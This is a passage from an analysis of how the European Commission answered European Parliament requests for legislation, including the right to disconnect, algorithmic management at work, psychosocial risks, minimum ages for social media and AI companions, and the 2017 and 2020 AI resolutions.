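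The Commission handled two of the other requests without proposing a law. Parliament wanted rules on private investors who finance lawsuits, and the Commission paid for a study and eventually decided against a law. Parliament also wanted EU legislation on the sale of citizenship to rich foreigners. The Commission thought the practice was already illegal, so it took Malta to court and won in 2025. Parliament arguably got what it wanted there without a new law, which a count of bills would not show.

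A bill may also be much weaker than Parliament's request. The Commission proposed a directive against treating trainees worse than other employees, but left fair pay to a non-binding recommendation. Members of the employment committee gave this a lukewarm welcome, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on quality traineeships, MEPs still disappointed*. The directive on AI liability was also weaker than requested, leaving the most contested demand to a later review.

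### How a concession sank the right to disconnect

Ridley's main case study is a request on workers' right to ignore work messages outside working hours, which Parliament adopted in January 2021, three months after the AI requests. The request included a complete draft directive. The subject was prominent because millions of people had begun working from home during the pandemic.

To reach an absolute majority, supporters of the request needed votes from members who opposed a new law. They accepted an amendment that cited a 2020 agreement between employers and trade unions on digital work and the need to give both sides time to carry it out. The amendment contradicted the rest of the text, which stressed urgency. Parliament adopted both the amendment and the request.

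The Commission replied on time and based its answer on the amendment. It proposed that employers and unions deal with the right to disconnect under their agreement. In an action plan, it also repeated its promise to answer Article 225 requests with a legislative act, which Ridley thought rang "rather hollow".

The right to disconnect survived for years in weaker forms. Several countries passed national laws that drew on Parliament's text, and the right was again among the main subjects of the EU labour law that the Commission was preparing in summer 2026 (money.ro, *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii*, 2026). The case suggests that requiring an absolute majority can harm a request, because winning enough votes may mean accepting a clause that the Commission can use to refuse it.

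### Algorithmic management at work

The pending request closest to the AI resolutions concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to recruit, schedule, monitor, assess or dismiss staff. On 11 November 2025 the employment committee approved a report on it by the rapporteur Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right EPP (file 2025/2080(INL)). The vote was 41 to 6, with 4 abstentions, and the committee asked for a directive (Agence Europe, *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*). It wanted to ban hiring or firing anyone based solely on an algorithm's decision (European Parliament, *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, urged members to reject the whole report (*Algorithmic Management Workplace*).

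The full Parliament adopted it on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The 451 votes were 90 more than it needed. However, members at the last minute removed the explicit call for a legislative initiative, after opposition led by the rapporteur's own group. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, thought the resulting ambiguity was unlikely to end the Commission's internal disagreement about whether to act.

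In paragraph 27 of the adopted text, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the European Parliament asks the Commission to carry out an impact assessment, with an extra test of the effects on competitiveness and small companies, and then to submit "a proposal on algorithmic management in the workplace". The paragraph no longer uses the word "directive", but Parliament is still in effect asking for one, because the paragraph names Article 153(2)(b) of the treaty as a legal basis, and under that provision the EU sets minimum standards for workers by directive. The recommendations in the annex, by contrast, apply only "if" the Commission submits a proposal.

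The recommendations are fairly modest. Employers would have to tell workers in writing what the software does, which data it collects, how it affects their working conditions and who oversees it. They would also have to consult workers' representatives before introducing or updating software that directly affects pay, evaluation, tasks or working time.

If a warehouse sets a target of 90 parcels an hour and a simple program cuts the bonus of anyone who misses it three days in a row, the AI Act does not apply, because the program follows a fixed rule and is not AI. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers such systems, but only for people who work through platforms such as delivery apps. Data protection law governs what the employer does with the workers' data but doesn't prevent an unreasonable target, as Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating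 Table*. Under Parliament's recommendations, the employer would have to explain the program and consult the workers' representatives on workload and safety, but could then introduce the target against their wishes. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore want collective bargaining over such systems.

The recommendations would also help the woman whose CV the supermarket's software ranked 212th. The supermarket would have to tell her about the software when she applied, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk and regardless of when the first copy came onto the market.

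Parliament admits that the evidence on how widely algorithmic management is used is poor. In a recital it reports estimates that between a quarter and 80 per cent of EU companies use some form of it. The survey figures on workers are more precise. A computer program monitors the performance of 26.5 per cent of workers and allocates tasks to 27.4 per cent.

### What the Commission has done since

The Commission replied on 10 March 2026, a week before the deadline. It welcomed the resolution's aims and repeated its commitment "to respond with a legislative act" to Article 225 requests. But it said it would wait for a consultation with employers and unions to end, concentrate on enforcing existing law, and consider "targeted complementary measures" only where current rules fall short (Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026)). A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak".

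The reply resembles the one on the right to disconnect, but events have since gone better for Parliament. In July the Commission opened a second round of consultation on a planned Quality Jobs Act. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, by the end of November Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission executive vice-president in charge of it, hoped the Commission would adopt the Act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. That would be just inside the one-year deadline of 17 December, though the Act would still be only a proposal.

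It is hard to say how much of this is due to the request. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management* notes that von der Leyen had already given a commissioner a related task in a letter of September 2024, 15 months before the vote. But the Commission was divided over the chapter in December 2025 and was planning to include it by the following summer. The request came at the right time to strengthen the officials who wanted the chapter, though trade unions were pressing for it too.

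The bill's wording may help show whether Parliament's request influenced it. A definition of algorithmic management that matches Parliament's would be weak evidence, because Parliament took its definition from the Platform Work Directive. Stronger evidence would be a duty to tell job applicants about the software when they apply, or a rule requiring consultation on software updates that affect pay.

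### Requests on stress at work and on minors

In autumn 2026 Parliament adopted another Article 225 request, on stress and other psychosocial risks at work, by 413 votes to 210. Members want employers to have binding duties to prevent such risks. *Parliament Has Spoken* (Williams Jimenez, 2026) argues that employers should have to assess workload, working time and autonomy. It also notes that the Commission must reply while it is drafting the Quality Jobs Act, and could include the subject in that act or quietly drop it.

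This request had a margin of 52 votes, and almost five times as many MEPs voted against it as against the algorithmic management request. It would also add to employers' duties at a time when the Commission has put competitiveness first in its announcements, proposals and adopted texts, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Parliament tried to address this objection in 2025 by asking for the competitiveness test itself.

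On 26 November 2025, Parliament adopted an ordinary own-initiative resolution on minors, drafted by the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose, by 483 votes to 92 with 86 abstentions. Members wanted an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Parents could give consent from the age of 13. The Commission was already working on a minimum age for social media, as von der Leyen had promised an expert panel on it two months earlier, but AI companions were a newer addition.

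Members also used the resolution to raise the problem of apps that use AI to create fake nude pictures. A week earlier, the Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act, and Parliament and the Council later added a ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images. The resolution probably did far less to bring about the ban than a scandal in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were found to be making sexualised fake pictures of real women and children on a large scale. Members also did not have to wait for the Commission to propose a suitable bill, because one happened to be open for amendment.

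### What the studies would have predicted for AI

Kreppel and Webb's data end before the 2020 AI resolutions and the laws that followed the 2017 resolution. Their findings can still provide a rough forecast, together with Ridley's point that clear and specific requests are more likely to receive a precise reply and to be carried out.

| Resolution | Should have helped | Should have hindered | What the Commission did |
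|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics, 2017 | Formal request, few competing proposals | Many subjects, vague verbs such as "consider", no draft law | Declined to promise a directive |
| AI ethics, 2020 | Prominent subject, draft law, 559 votes | Commission had already published its own design | Proposed a law within six months, mostly on its own design |
| AI liability, 2020 | Draft law, 626 votes, one clear subject | Opposition from business, high-risk list left blank | Proposed a weaker law two years later, then withdrew it |
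| Intellectual property, 2020 | 612 votes | No formal request, no draft law, hesitant wording | Proposed no law |

Salience explains the outcomes in this comparison well. AI regulation, one of Commission president von der Leyen's first promises in 2019, got the fastest and most ambitious response. Robots in 2017 and copyright in machine-made works in 2020 were specialist subjects.

The institutional links in Kreppel and Webb's data include the rapporteur's ties to a national government, which might help a report win support in the Council. These ties cannot explain why the four results differ, because all four rapporteurs belonged to parties that were in government at home when Parliament voted: Delvaux's in Luxembourg, García del Blanco's in Spain, Voss's in Germany and Séjourné's in France. A link to the Commission's own plans explains the results better, because the ethics request dealt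 with a law that the Commission had already announced.

Ideology also explains little. Voss belongs to the same German party as von der Leyen, and his liability request received more votes than any of the others, yet it did worse than the ethics request from a Spanish Socialist. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but the pattern agrees with what Webb and Kreppel found.

The forecast is most wrong about the liability request. The request had nearly everything that Ridley recommends, including a draft law, which she thinks "can only be advantageous". The draft had gaps, but the Commission did not give these as its reason for leaving out strict liability. The weaker bill it proposed failed in 2025, after the Commission's priorities had changed. The studies cover what makes the Commission take up a request, which it had already done by 2022. If the Commission takes up a request on AI today,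 it could still withdraw the resulting bill before negotiations finish, within limits set by the Court of Justice.
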